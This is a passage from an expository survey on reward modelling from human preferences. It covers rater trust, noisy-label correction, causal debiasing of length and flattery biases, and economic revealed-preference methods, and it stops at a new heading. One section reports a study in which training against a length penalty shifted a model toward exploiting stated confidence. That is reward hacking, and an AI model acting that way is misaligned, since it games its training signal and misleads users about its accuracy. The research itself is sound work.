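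A positive value means the rater is reliable, zero means the rater chooses at random, and a negative value means the rater tends to prefer the worse option.

If two raters judge the same pair, the ratio of their log-odds gives their relative trust. Suppose Dora picks A 88% of the time and Emil picks it 27% of the time. Their log-odds are about 2 and −1, so Emil's trust is −0.5 times Dora's. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the data identify the rewards and trust values up to a shift and a change of scale if comparisons link all the items and overlapping comparisons link all the raters with nonzero trust. But the scale factor can be negative, so A could be better by 2, with Dora reliable and Emil contrary, or worse by 2, with Dora contrary and Emil reliable.

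The method follows the majority of raters. Training starts with equal trust in every rater and a reward of zero for everything, so the larger group sets the initial direction. The method then learns to trust that group and reverse the other group's judgements. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one contrary rater, it always found the right direction, but with one reliable rater and three contrary ones, it always found the wrong one. When training began with large random rewards instead of zeros, it found the right direction in only 36% of runs, even with three reliable raters out of four.

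The method also worked in a simulated task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. With one contrary rater out of four, it reached a success rate of about 85%, while standard training stayed near zero. The theorem doesn't cover this test because no two raters judged the same pair. The only link between raters was the neural network that learned a single reward from all of them.

Signed trust can correct for a rater who disagrees with the others, but not for a bias that all the raters share. If everyone's choices depend on $R$ plus a bonus for length, the method learns the sum and assigns everyone positive trust. The method also assumes that each rater's trust is the same for every question. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using negative trust where people legitimately want different things, because it would count a minority's choices as votes for what the minority opposes.

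### Adding some correct answers

A small set of answers of known quality can reveal a shared bias that no amount of agreement between raters would show. If the analyst knows the true quality of 400 answers, they can correlate it with Dora's readings. The correlation should be about 0.80, give or take 0.02, which is precise enough to reject the 0.88 from the three-rater formula. This comparison needs no assumption about how Dora's errors relate to Emil's.

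Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use correct labels to train a reward model when the error rate differs from one response to the next. Each response has a single label, "good" or "bad". Let $\mu$ be the probability that a good response gets the label "bad", and $\nu$ the probability that a bad one gets the label "good". If these rates are known, the correction is simple. Code the labels as 1 and 0, and replace a label $r$ by

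$$\frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

If both error rates are 20%, "good" counts as 1.33 and "bad" as −0.33. A good response then averages $0.8\times1.33-0.2\times0.33=1$ and a bad one averages 0, which are the correct values. Pan and colleagues apply the same idea to the training loss and prove that the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on correct labels. As in Dawid and Skene's model, labels have to be better than chance, which here means $\mu+\nu<1$.

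Finding the error rates is harder, because noisy labels alone generally don't identify them. Pan and colleagues train one network to estimate the rates for each response, so that the corrected labels resemble the correct labels of similar responses. But this resemblance may not be enough to determine the rates. Suppose that 80% of a certain type of response is good, and that raters approve 62% of it. They could be rejecting $\mu=25\%$ of the good responses and approving $\nu=10\%$ of the bad ones, or both rates could be 30%. Pan and colleagues' identification theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the corrected labels match the correct ones separately among good responses and among bad ones. If experts rechecked some of the responses that raters had already labelled, the analyst could count both kinds of error directly.

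Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. They treated the original scores as the truth and turned them into good-or-bad labels. They kept 5% of the labels correct and used a program to add errors to the rest, at rates that varied between responses. The table gives $R^2$ on correct test labels, where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average.

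| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Correction with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best rival method, also with correct labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Allowing error rates to vary produced most of the improvement on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, and just under half on HelpSteer. An 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained with the corrected reward model also scored higher on a test of resistance to harmful requests (0.794) than one trained with the uncorrected reward model (0.665).

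In principle, this approach can correct a bias that all raters share, because it compares their labels with correct labels and not with each other. If raters approve too many long answers, the comparison will show it, provided the correct labels don't contain the same bias. Pan and colleagues suggest getting correct labels from expert audits or repeated annotation, but repeated annotation would fail here, since asking more people who favour long answers only repeats the bias. In their experiments on UltraFeedback, the "correct" labels come from scores that GPT-4 assigned, so CleanRM learned to recover GPT-4's opinion, including any biases it had.

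## Can what raters value be separated from what merely sways them?

Correct answers can expose a bias that all raters share, but somebody has to supply them. Another approach is to identify the features of a text that influence raters' choices, such as accuracy, tone and length, and train the reward model only on the ones raters value. *Causal representation learning* studies how to recover such hidden factors, and their effects on each other, from raw data such as text or images. Applying it here is difficult because many different sets of factors can explain the same texts, and even if we found the right set, we would still need to learn which factors people value.

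### Why raw data do not reveal their factors

Suppose hidden factors $s$ produce each text $x$ through an unknown invertible function, $x=f(s)$, and the factors are statistically independent. Recovering $s$ from $x$ alone is called nonlinear independent component analysis. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that this is impossible without further assumptions.

A simple case shows why. Let accuracy $a$ and wordiness $w$ be independent, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, and define

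$$u=\frac{a+w}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{a-w}{\sqrt2}.$$

The variables $u$ and $v$ are also independent standard Gaussians, and together they determine $a$ and $w$. So the same texts could have come from either pair, and a reward model that used $u$ as its measure of accuracy would reward wordiness as much as accuracy.

This problem arises only with Gaussian factors if $f$ is linear, but it always arises if $f$ can have any shape, because one can stretch any continuous factor into a Gaussian, rotate the factors as above, and absorb the stretching into $f$. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes a simpler method, due to Georges Darmois, which replaces the first measurement with its percentile, the second with its percentile among cases with the same first measurement, and so on. The results are independent whatever the data, so finding independent factors is no evidence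 that they are the real ones.

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) shows that the ambiguity can be removed by observing an additional variable, such as the time, that changes how the factors are distributed. Suppose the texts come from two websites, and wordiness has a variance of 4 on the second site instead of 1. Accuracy and wordiness are independent on both sites, but $u$ and $v$ have a covariance of $(1-4)/2=-1.5$ on the second, so the analyst can reject $u$ and $v$. With enough variation of this kind, the data identify the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each.

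An experimenter can create such variation by intervening on one factor at a time. Other theorems use several views of the same item that share only some factors. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) instead assumes sparse mixing, roughly meaning that each factor affects only some of the measurements. Most of this work assumes unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that two of the main results give no guidance on how much data an analyst needs.

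### What preference data would have to contain

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask when preference data would reveal how each feature affects raters' choices. They model a prompt and its two answers as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and the rater's choice as the outcome. They aim to predict what a rater would choose if shown a different pair.

The first of three starting assumptions, *consistency*, is that the recorded choice is the one the rater makes when shown the recorded texts. This assumption would fail if the screen cut off the end of an answer that the dataset stores in full.

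The second, *unconfoundedness*, is that the texts a rater sees are unrelated to how that rater would judge them. It fails easily when people write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask about specialist topics, get answers full of jargon, and tend to like them. Other users rarely see such answers. A reward model trained on the pooled data may learn that people in general like jargon in medical answers, when only the experts do. Assigning prompts at random would prevent this, and so would adjusting for expertise if the developer knows who the experts are.

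The third, *positivity*, is that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing. No dataset of texts could satisfy this in practice, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make two weaker assumptions: that a limited set of features determines the reward, and that every combination of those features is possible, which they call *latent positivity*. If complete answers, which are usually long, were always long, latent positivity would fail, and no number of comparisons could show whether raters were responding to completeness or to length.

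Even a strong correlation that falls short of this can cause problems. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect on UltraFeedback, which scores answers for truthfulness and for how well they follow instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, then trained reward models on the resulting choices, using training sets that differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated. The last column gives accuracy on new pairs in which the correlation was negative.

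| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

In the full dataset the correlation is 0.63. A developer who tested only on similar data would see almost no sign of the problem, since accuracy in the middle column falls by less than two points. Every combination of scores was still possible in these training sets, so this was an estimation failure that more data could eventually have fixed.

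Confounding had a larger effect. In the Anthropic dataset described earlier, raters who judged helpfulness and raters who judged harmlessness saw different sorts of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with added synthetic labels for how each group would have judged the other group's prompts. They gave the reward models the objective that applied to each choice, although ordinary data doesn't record the objective a user had in mind. When each objective always appeared with the same type of prompt in training, all three models scored just under 55% on the unfamiliar combinations, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose as they mixed the prompts. It rose further, especially when there was little mixing, if they trained the model's internal features not to reveal the objective.

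Even if all the assumptions hold, the data identify only what causes raters to choose one answer over another, which is not the same as what they value. If a randomised trial padded half of the answers, raters biased towards longer answers would pick the padded ones more often, and the analyst would correctly conclude that padding causes people to choose an answer. Causal methods can distinguish a feature that affects choices from one that merely accompanies good answers, but the analyst needs more than these methods to tell whether raters endorse that feature or are only swayed by it.

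### Removing whatever tracks a stand-in

One option is for the analyst to name the unwanted influence. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that the analyst can observe a stand-in $S$ for it, such as an answer's length or the presence of a flattering phrase. As before, hidden factors produce the text through an invertible function, but now the factors may influence each other. Ng and colleagues call the factors that depend on $S$ *spurious*. They call the remaining factors, $Z_C$, which are the largest set independent of $S$, "bias-free".

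Their first theorem shows that the analyst can recover $Z_C$ as a group. The analyst fits a model of the texts for each value of $S$ and requires one part of the model's representation to be independent of $S$. That part then contains all the information in $Z_C$ and nothing else. It may mix the individual factors, but a reward model can learn from any invertible recoding of them.

The proof shows that spurious factors can't leak into the learned part. Suppose the learned part were accuracy plus a tenth of wordiness. Long answers are wordier, so the distribution of this mixture would differ between long and short answers. But the analyst has required the distribution to be the same for both, so the model can't have learned this mixture. To exclude every such mixture, the theorem assumes that any event involving the spurious factors is more likely at some values of $S$ than at others. Ng and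 colleagues add that two values of $S$, such as "long" and "short", can be enough.

This assumption is much stronger than it sounds. Suppose that accuracy and tone are independent standard Gaussians, and that the pair is independent of wordiness and length. If we rotate the pair, as in the earlier example, by an angle that depends on the answer's wordiness, its distribution stays the same whatever the angle. The rotated pair is therefore independent of length, and a model built on it fits the texts perfectly, yet both of its values change with wordiness. The theorem still holds only because its assumption excludes this setup entirely, since the event "the first rotated value is positive" involves wordiness but has a probability of one half at every length. So the guarantee doesn't cover what looks like the easiest case, in which quality and wordiness are unrelated.

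The method can still work in practice, because the networks that learn the representation may favour simpler solutions than this one. On synthetic data with a two-valued stand-in, the learned and true factors predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83. Ng and colleagues also tested two biases they planted in text. In the first, they added "Yes, you are right." mostly to preferred answers, so that agreeing with the user looked like a mark of quality. In the second, the model had to tell positive shoe reviews from negative ones after training on positive reviews about colour and negative reviews about size. They then varied these links in the test data. The table gives each method's worst-case accuracy.

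| Method | Flattering phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues' method | 63% | 60% |
| Rival that penalises dependence on the bias | 54% | 34% |
| Standard reward model | 47% | 31% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

The method avoided the collapse that the others suffered on the reviews, though its 60% is not far above guessing. Most of the improvement over the standard model's 31% came from the new representation itself, since a reward model that used all the learned factors, including the spurious ones, scored 55% in its worst case. Discarding the spurious factors had more effect on a separate measure of reliance on colour and size, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

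### Should a good score be unrelated to length?

Independence is a sensible requirement for a phrase like "Yes, you are right", which anyone can add to an answer without changing its content. It is a less sensible requirement for length, because some questions need long answers.

Suppose that raters care only about completeness, and that 80% of long answers are complete but only 20% of short ones are. If a complete answer is worth 1 and an incomplete one 0, the average true reward is 0.8 for long answers and 0.2 for short ones. The true reward therefore depends on length, so a reward model that is independent of length must be wrong. With length as the stand-in, Ng and colleagues' definition makes completeness a spurious factor, and their method would discard it. The theorem would still be correct, but the "bias-free" reward model would not be what a developer wants.

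Training experiments suggest that this is a practical concern. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a standard reward model and subtracted a penalty for each word fragment in the response. This penalty is cruder than a length-independent representation but has the same purpose. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 fragments to 170, as intended, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions also fell, from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty neither lowered accuracy nor raised confidence. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training had shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. They note that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to favour answers that sound sure.

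They also re-examined a published correction that removes the relationship between reward and length after training. Across all answers in one benchmark, it cut the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But choices are made among answers to the same prompt, and there the four strongest reward models they tested now favoured shorter answers. In three of them, the correlation was larger in size than before the correction.

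A better benchmark might not reveal such failures. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that overshoots or moves the bias elsewhere, even if the benchmark includes the true reward of every answer. The outcome depends on what the system writes after training on the corrected reward, and those answers may differ from the ones in the benchmark. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to show that it worked.

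*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes a more suitable criterion. Length should make no difference to the reward *when correctness is held fixed*:

$$\text{reward}\ \perp\ \text{length}\ \mid\ \text{correctness},$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". In the example above, with completeness in place of correctness, the true reward passes this test. Every complete answer is worth 1 and every incomplete one 0, at any length. School mathematics suits the criterion well, because one can check the answer and then pad or compress the solution without making it wrong.

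For most questions people ask chatbots, the analyst would have to decide what else to hold fixed besides correctness, such as completeness, clarity or evidence. But this amounts to listing what raters value, which the reward model was supposed to learn. Length may also matter in its own right. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a summary, which should be more concise than a piece of creative writing. A reward model that ignored length once correctness was fixed could not prefer the shorter of two accurate summaries.

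### Keeping only what every rater uses

If the analyst can't name the unwanted influence, differences between raters may reveal it. In their second theorem, Ng and colleagues assume that each rater $k$ responds to a limited set of factors $A_k$, and that the reward this rater assigns is a weighted sum of them plus noise:

$$R_k=\sum_{i\in A_k} w_{k,i}\,Z_i+\varepsilon_k.$$

In the example, one rater relies on factors 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another relies on factors 3, 4 and 5. Under the theorem, the data identify the factors common to all raters, here 3 and 4, as a group.

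Sparsity makes this possible. Suppose the analyst's representation mixed factor 5 into factor 3, so that it contained $Z_3+Z_5$ instead of $Z_3$. To reproduce the first rater's rewards, the analyst would have to subtract factor 5, so the first rater would appear to use five factors instead of four. A method that explains each rater with as few factors as possible would reject this representation. The method could still mix factor 3 into factor 5, because only the second rater uses factor 5, and that rater already uses factor 3. So the theorem guarantees only that the shared factors can be recovered.

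The theorem needs at least as many linearly independent sets of weights as there are factors, so five factors require at least five raters. The proof also requires that the fitted model use no more factors for each rater, and have no more factors shared by all raters, than there really are. An analyst would have to know or guess these numbers. Finally, the proof assumes that the analyst observes a noisy value of each rater's reward, whereas RLHF datasets usually record only which answer the rater preferred.

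The shared factors are the valued ones only under two further conditions. Every rater must respond to every valued factor, and no spurious factor may sway every rater. If factor 3 is accuracy and factor 4 is length, the method recovers them together, and the reward model can reward both. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor every rater uses would be indistinguishable from a valued one. The three-rater formula failed for the same reason when Dora, Emil and Farah all liked long answers.

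The first condition can fail just as easily. If one rater in a hundred never checks citations, not everyone uses citation accuracy, and the method discards it along with the biases. The method also ignores how much raters care about a factor, so it keeps one that every rater weighs slightly and drops one that 99 care about deeply and the last ignores. Recruiting more raters makes it more likely that somebody is unaffected by length, but also that somebody is indifferent to something important. Ng and colleagues' experiments test only the stand-in method, so there is no evidence yet of how this one behaves with real raters.

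### Letting the reward model sort the factors

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without stand-ins or information about raters. Their system, CausalRM, splits a language model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from the first part alone. A separate network learns to predict raters' choices from the second part, and training adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail. The method rests on an *invariance assumption* that the reward should be independent of non-causal factors, which the second part is meant to hold.

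But this procedure sorts features by whether they help to predict choices. If raters consistently favour long answers, length helps to predict their choices, so training will tend to put it in the first part, along with accuracy.

Yang and colleagues prove an identification theorem that avoids this difficulty by assuming several environments that differ only in their spurious factors. For example, raters might have the same values in every dataset while the link between length and quality varies. The theorem requires the learned representation to have the same distribution in every environment, but CausalRM's training uses no information about environments, so nothing in it enforces this condition. The theorem also relies on the same strong assumption about variability as Ng and colleagues' first theorem, with environments in place of the stand-in.

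CausalRM nevertheless did well in tests. On mathematics datasets unlike its training data, it picked the preferred answer 85.6% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a standard reward model. Its scores varied less with length than those of two methods designed to correct for length. When the researchers changed a correct final answer to a wrong one and left the rest of the solution alone, CausalRM lowered its score in 86% of cases, while the standard model did so in 65%.

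To test CausalRM against a planted bias, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones, then tested the models on data where the phrase was equally common in both. The standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points and CausalRM's by only 1.7. This is the most surprising result, because the phrase strongly predicted choices in training, so a method that keeps whatever predicts choices should have kept it. Something else in the design must have helped, and without knowing what, a developer can't be sure it would also work against a subtler bias.

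### Asking raters for their reasons

A rater can also say which feature mattered. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. If the large box is red and the small one blue in every comparison, a reward model may learn to prefer red. The rater can remove the ambiguity by giving a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box."

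Their method represents each clip of the robot's behaviour as a vector $\phi$ and each reason as a vector $\psi$, and splits the clip into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}.$$

Training requires the first part to account for the rater's choice. In the stricter of two versions, the remainder must also add the same amount to both clips' scores, so that colour can't account for the choice.

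Hwang and colleagues tested this with simulated cubes, swapping the colours after training. For a picking task learned from images, a standard reward model preferred the correct clip only 17% of the time after the swap, because it had learned to choose almost entirely by colour. Training it on four tasks together raised this to 53%, since the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two. The identification theorems describe this benefit of several environments. Adding reasons raised it to 96%. In a version without images, the new method scored 78% after the swap with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, while the standard model scored 54%.

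A program generated all of these reasons, and they were always true. The simulated rater chose by size and ignored colour, so the only confusion between the two was in the reward model. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real people's reasons may be unreliable. People swayed by length are unlikely to give it as their reason. They may sincerely say that the longer answer was more thorough, even when it only repeated itself. The method would then treat thoroughness as the cause of the choice, and the reward model would learn to score padding as thoroughness.

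## What can be learned by changing the situation in which people choose?

An analyst who doubts people's stated reasons can change something that shouldn't affect their choices and see whether it does. If a rater picks the answer on the left, and still picks the one on the left after the two answers swap places, the rater chose by position rather than content. As discussed earlier, new environments and discount factors help narrow down the reward of a person who chooses rationally. When people may not choose rationally, variation can also help the analyst decide which choices to trust.

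### Counting only choices that never reverse

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a cautious rule for judging what makes people better off. An *ancillary condition* is any feature of the situation that may affect a choice but that the analyst considers irrelevant to how good the options are, such as which option is the default. One option is *unambiguously chosen* over another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

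Suppose someone picks fruit over cake when ordering a day ahead, but cake over fruit when both are on the table, and never picks crisps when either is available. A rule that ranks one option above another only if the second is never chosen when the first is available would rank both fruit and cake above crisps, but would not rank them against each other. One could argue that the earlier choice is wiser because it is free of temptation, or that people only appreciate cake properly when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say that patterns of choice can't settle this dispute, so an analyst who discards one of the two choices is making a normative assumption.

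The rule's rankings never form a cycle. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. Then the person would never choose B when A is available, C when B is available, or A when C is available. Offered all three, they would have nothing left to choose, even though they must choose one. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other rule under which a person's choice never counts as a mistake leaves more pairs unranked.

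Even so, a single reversal removes a ranking. Raters who choose the longer answer 73% of the time also sometimes choose the shorter one, so the rule can't rank the two. But if a bias toward length decided every choice, the rule would rank the longer answer first. Bernheim and Rangel accept this because they define welfare by choice, without reference to an underlying objective. An analyst who believes there is such an objective can rely on the rule only if choices that never reverse are never mistakes.

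### When a default sways half the people

The analyst often sees each person choose only once, so can't tell whose choice would have reversed in a different situation. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to work out the size of each group anyway. Suppose an employer randomly assigns new staff to one of two rules for joining a pension plan. When staff must opt in, 30% enrol. When they must opt out, 80% stay enrolled.

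| Group | Must opt in | Must opt out | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently want to enrol | Enrol | Enrol | 30% |
| Consistently don't want to | Stay out | Stay out | 20% |
| Swayed by the default | Stay out | Enrol | 50% |

Staff who opt in when the default is not to enrol must want to enrol, and staff who opt out when the default is enrolment must want to stay out. Everyone else follows whichever default they are given. Half the staff choose the same thing under either default, and 30 of those 50, or 60%, want to enrol.

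This calculation needs four assumptions. The first is that the default doesn't change what people want. The second is that which default people get is unrelated to who they are, which random assignment ensures. The third is that people who would choose the same option under either default really want it. The fourth is that the default pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, which Goldin and Reck call *frame monotonicity*.

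The last assumption fails if some people are contrarians who enrol only when they have to opt in. They would be among both the 30% who opt in under one rule and the 20% who opt out under the other, so they could make up to 20% of the staff. At 20%, only 10% of staff would consistently want to enrol and nobody would consistently want to stay out. If there may be contrarians, a majority enrolling under both rules doesn't prove that most staff want to enrol. For example, if 60% enrolled under opt-in and 70% under opt-out, possibly only 30% would want to.

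If all four assumptions hold, between 30% and 80% of staff want to enrol, depending on what the swayed half want. One view is that people whose choice depends on the default have no preference that counts, so the 60% among consistent staff is the final answer. Another is that the swayed have the same preferences as everyone else, so 60% of them want to enrol too. But the two groups may well differ. For example, if people who want to enrol have a lot to gain, and people who want to stay out have little to lose, the first group will more often make the effort to override the default. People who want to stay out would then make up a larger share of the swayed half than of the consistent half.

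Goldin and Reck analyse data from a large American health care and insurance firm that switched from opt-in to opt-out enrolment in 1998. Enrolment was 49.1% among staff hired before the change and 85.9% among those hired after it. Under the four assumptions, 63.2% of employees were consistent, meaning they would make the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of those wanted to enrol.

| Assumption about the employees swayed by the default | Share of all employees who want to enrol |
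|---|---|
| None, and some may be contrarians | 35.0–100% |
| None, but there are no contrarians | 49.1–85.9% |
| They want to enrol no more often than consistent employees do | 49.1–77.7% |
| They want to enrol exactly as often as consistent employees do | 77.7% |
| They want to enrol as often as consistent employees of the same income, age, sex and race | 75.0% |
| They follow the default because too little is at stake for them | 69.2% |

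All six rows are compatible with the two enrolment rates. Goldin and Reck doubt the fourth row because groups with more consistent employees were also keener to enrol.

A second experiment can reveal what some of the people swayed by the default want. Suppose the employer gives a random half of the staff a much simpler form, and with this form 35% enrol under opt-in and 65% under opt-out. The swayed group shrinks from 50% to 30% of staff. The 20% of staff who now choose consistently consist of 5% who want to enrol and 15% who don't, so only a quarter of this group want to enrol. The possible share of all staff who want to enrol narrows to between 35% and 65%. For this to work, the simpler form must not change what anyone wants or make anyone more likely to follow the default. Any estimate of what the remaining 30% want is still an extrapolation.

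An analyst could use the same method on raters by showing them each pair of answers in both orders. This would show how many raters are swayed by order, but not how many are swayed by length, because swapping the answers doesn't change which one is longer. Raters who always pick the longer answer would count as consistent. Goldin and Reck acknowledge this limit and give the example of employees who stay out under both rules only because they overvalue spending now.

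### Options that people did not notice

People also choose badly when they overlook the better option, as the shopper did with the cheaper peanuts. Economists often model this in two stages. A person first narrows the options to a shortlist, perhaps without realising it, and then picks the one they like best. The analyst sees which option the person picked but not which options were on the shortlist.

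Suppose someone picks tea when offered tea, coffee and juice, but picks coffee when there is no juice. In one standard model, removing an option that a person hadn't noticed doesn't change which others they notice. Because removing the juice changed the choice, the person must have noticed the juice and preferred tea to it. We can't tell whether they prefer tea or coffee, since they may have overlooked coffee the first time or tea the second. If they had picked tea both times, we could infer nothing about their preferences under this model, because they might have noticed only the tea.

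Freer and Nosratabadi (2024), in *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, prove that four prominent attention models reveal preferences only when choices look irrational. The paper measures the effect using an earlier experiment, in which 113 students in Japan each made 20 choices from menus of two to eight payment plans. The ten plans formed 45 pairs to rank. The standard model of rational choice revealed 63% of these rankings on average, while the most informative of the four attention models revealed 2%, or about one pair.

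The averages cover different students, because each includes only those whose choices fitted its model. Rational choice fitted a third of the students, while two of the attention models fitted more than 90%. Three of the four attention models also explained the data better than rational choice did after a correction for their flexibility. An analyst who picked the best-fitting model would therefore learn almost nothing about what the students wanted.

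Adding the assumption that students always considered at least two options raised the share of revealed rankings to about 20%. The gain was similar for every model, including one with no other rule about how people form shortlists. The assumption hardly changed how many students each model fitted, so the choices were little evidence for or against it.

### What price changes add

Changing the price is another way to vary the situation. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) assumes that people have the same tastes but consider a product only if its price is below a threshold, which differs from person to person. Suppose the product is worth \$10 to everyone, but half of people stop considering it above \$5, another 30% stop above \$8, and the remaining 20% always consider it. As the price rises, the share who buy falls from 100% to 50%, then to 20%, and finally to zero at \$10.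 The last buyers leave because the price has reached what the product is worth to them. Since everyone has the same tastes, the analyst can conclude that it is worth \$10 to the others too.

This changes the estimated harm from a price rise. If the price rises from \$4 to \$6, half the people stop buying a product that is worth \$10 to them. Each of them loses \$6, the difference between that value and the old price. An analyst who assumed that they had noticed the product and rejected it would estimate the loss at no more than \$2.

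The result depends on shared tastes and on some people always paying attention. Without the second assumption, sales might stop because nobody is paying attention, so the price at which they stop gives only a lower limit on the product's worth. Patel also proves that shared tastes and differing attention can always explain sales to fully attentive people with different tastes, at least in a common model where the price is small relative to income. In one example, two thirds of people buy at \$1 and one third at \$2. If tastes differ, the third who stop buying at \$2 lose less than \$1 each, but if attention differs, they lose at least \$2 each.

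Patel cites a 2021 result by Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, who showed that price changes can separate tastes from attention when there are at least three options and attention follows one of two specific models. Experimenters can also make an overlooked feature hard to miss. In a study Patel describes, Chetty, Looney and Kroft displayed prices that included sales tax, which American shops normally add at the till, and demand fell significantly. They trusted the choices people made when the tax was displayed.

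An analyst may be able to estimate how large people's errors are without knowing what causes them. Allen and Rehbeck (2020), in *Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model*, assume that each choice comes within some amount $\varepsilon$ of the best one. Suppose someone buys a coffee at \$5 one day but refuses one at \$4 the next. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, no fixed value explains both choices. If $\varepsilon$ is 50 cents, the first choice means the coffee is worth at least \$4.50 to them and the second means it is worth at most \$4.50. So 50 cents is the smallest $\varepsilon$ that explains both choices, and the analyst assumes that errors at new prices will be no larger. However, someone who always overvalues coffee by \$1 may choose consistently, and the method would then find no error.

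### A user whose bias leaves no trace

An AI system that adapts to its user often has only the user's choices to learn from. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Lucas Biechy and colleagues ask whether such a system could discover that the user misjudges how well the options work. Their user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with its own unknown probability $\mu$ of success. The user wants successes and learns from experience by *Thompson sampling*. Before each choice, the user randomly draws a plausible success rate for every option from their current beliefs, then picks the option with the highest draw. The system sees only which option the user picks.

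In the simplest kind of bias, the user perceives a real success as a success with probability $u$, and a real failure as a success with probability $v$. An option with success rate $\mu$ therefore seems to succeed at the rate

$$u\mu+v(1-\mu)=v+(u-v)\mu.$$

Biechy and colleagues prove that this user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose options really succeed at those rates. In any round, if both users have recorded the same results so far, they have the same beliefs and are equally likely to pick each option. The biased user then perceives a success with the same probability that the unbiased user gets one. Every sequence of choices is therefore equally likely for both users, however long the observer watches.

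The table shows how three options would seem to users with different biases.

| True success rate | $u=0.75,\ v=0.15$ | $u=0.5,\ v=0.5$ | $u=0.3,\ v=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 50% | 40% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| 20% | 27% | 50% | 70% |

When $u$ is larger than $v$, the options seem closer together than they are but keep their order. The user comes to favour the best one, so an assistant that recommends the user's favourite will recommend correctly. When $u$ and $v$ are equal, the user learns nothing from experience. When $v$ is larger, the order reverses, and the same assistant will recommend the worst option. The observer has to assume that $u$ exceeds $v$ or learn it from something other than the choices, as with raters who might be wrong more often than right.

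Simulation results matched the theorem. Across six sets of options and biases, standard classifiers given 500 choices per user were correct about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, did no better with up to 400 choices. An observer who also saw the real outcomes could gradually tell the two users apart.

### The confirmation trap

People may also misperceive results because of what they already believe. Biechy and colleagues model this confirmation bias with a user who notices every success of an option but quickly becomes less likely to notice its failures as their confidence in it grows.

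Suppose a user starts with no idea how often an option works. After $n$ perceived successes and no perceived failures, they estimate its success rate at $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which leaves a doubt of $1/(n+2)$. Suppose also that their chance of noticing a failure is the square of that doubt. If the option always fails, they notice the first failure with probability 1/4. If they miss it, they notice the second with probability 1/9, then the third with probability 1/16, and so on. The probability that they never notice one, if they keep choosing the option, is

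$$\Big(1-\tfrac14\Big)\Big(1-\tfrac19\Big)\Big(1-\tfrac1{16}\Big)\cdots=\tfrac12.$$

So there is an even chance that this user will go on believing in something that has never worked.

The user could still escape by trying something else, but this also becomes less likely as their confidence grows. Biechy and colleagues prove that the user has a nonzero probability of staying with an inferior option for ever, provided they don't start out thinking that another option could easily be close to perfect. An unbiased user's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, as it does for the improving learners that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied, but the biased user's expected average loss does not.

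In one simulation, four options succeeded 50%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, and users began with a good opinion of the first. Compared with always picking the best option, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users after 1,000 choices. Of the 4,000 biased users, 1,824 were stuck on the first option. An assistant that took this persistence as evidence of what suits them would help keep them on that option.

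### Making an option fail on purpose

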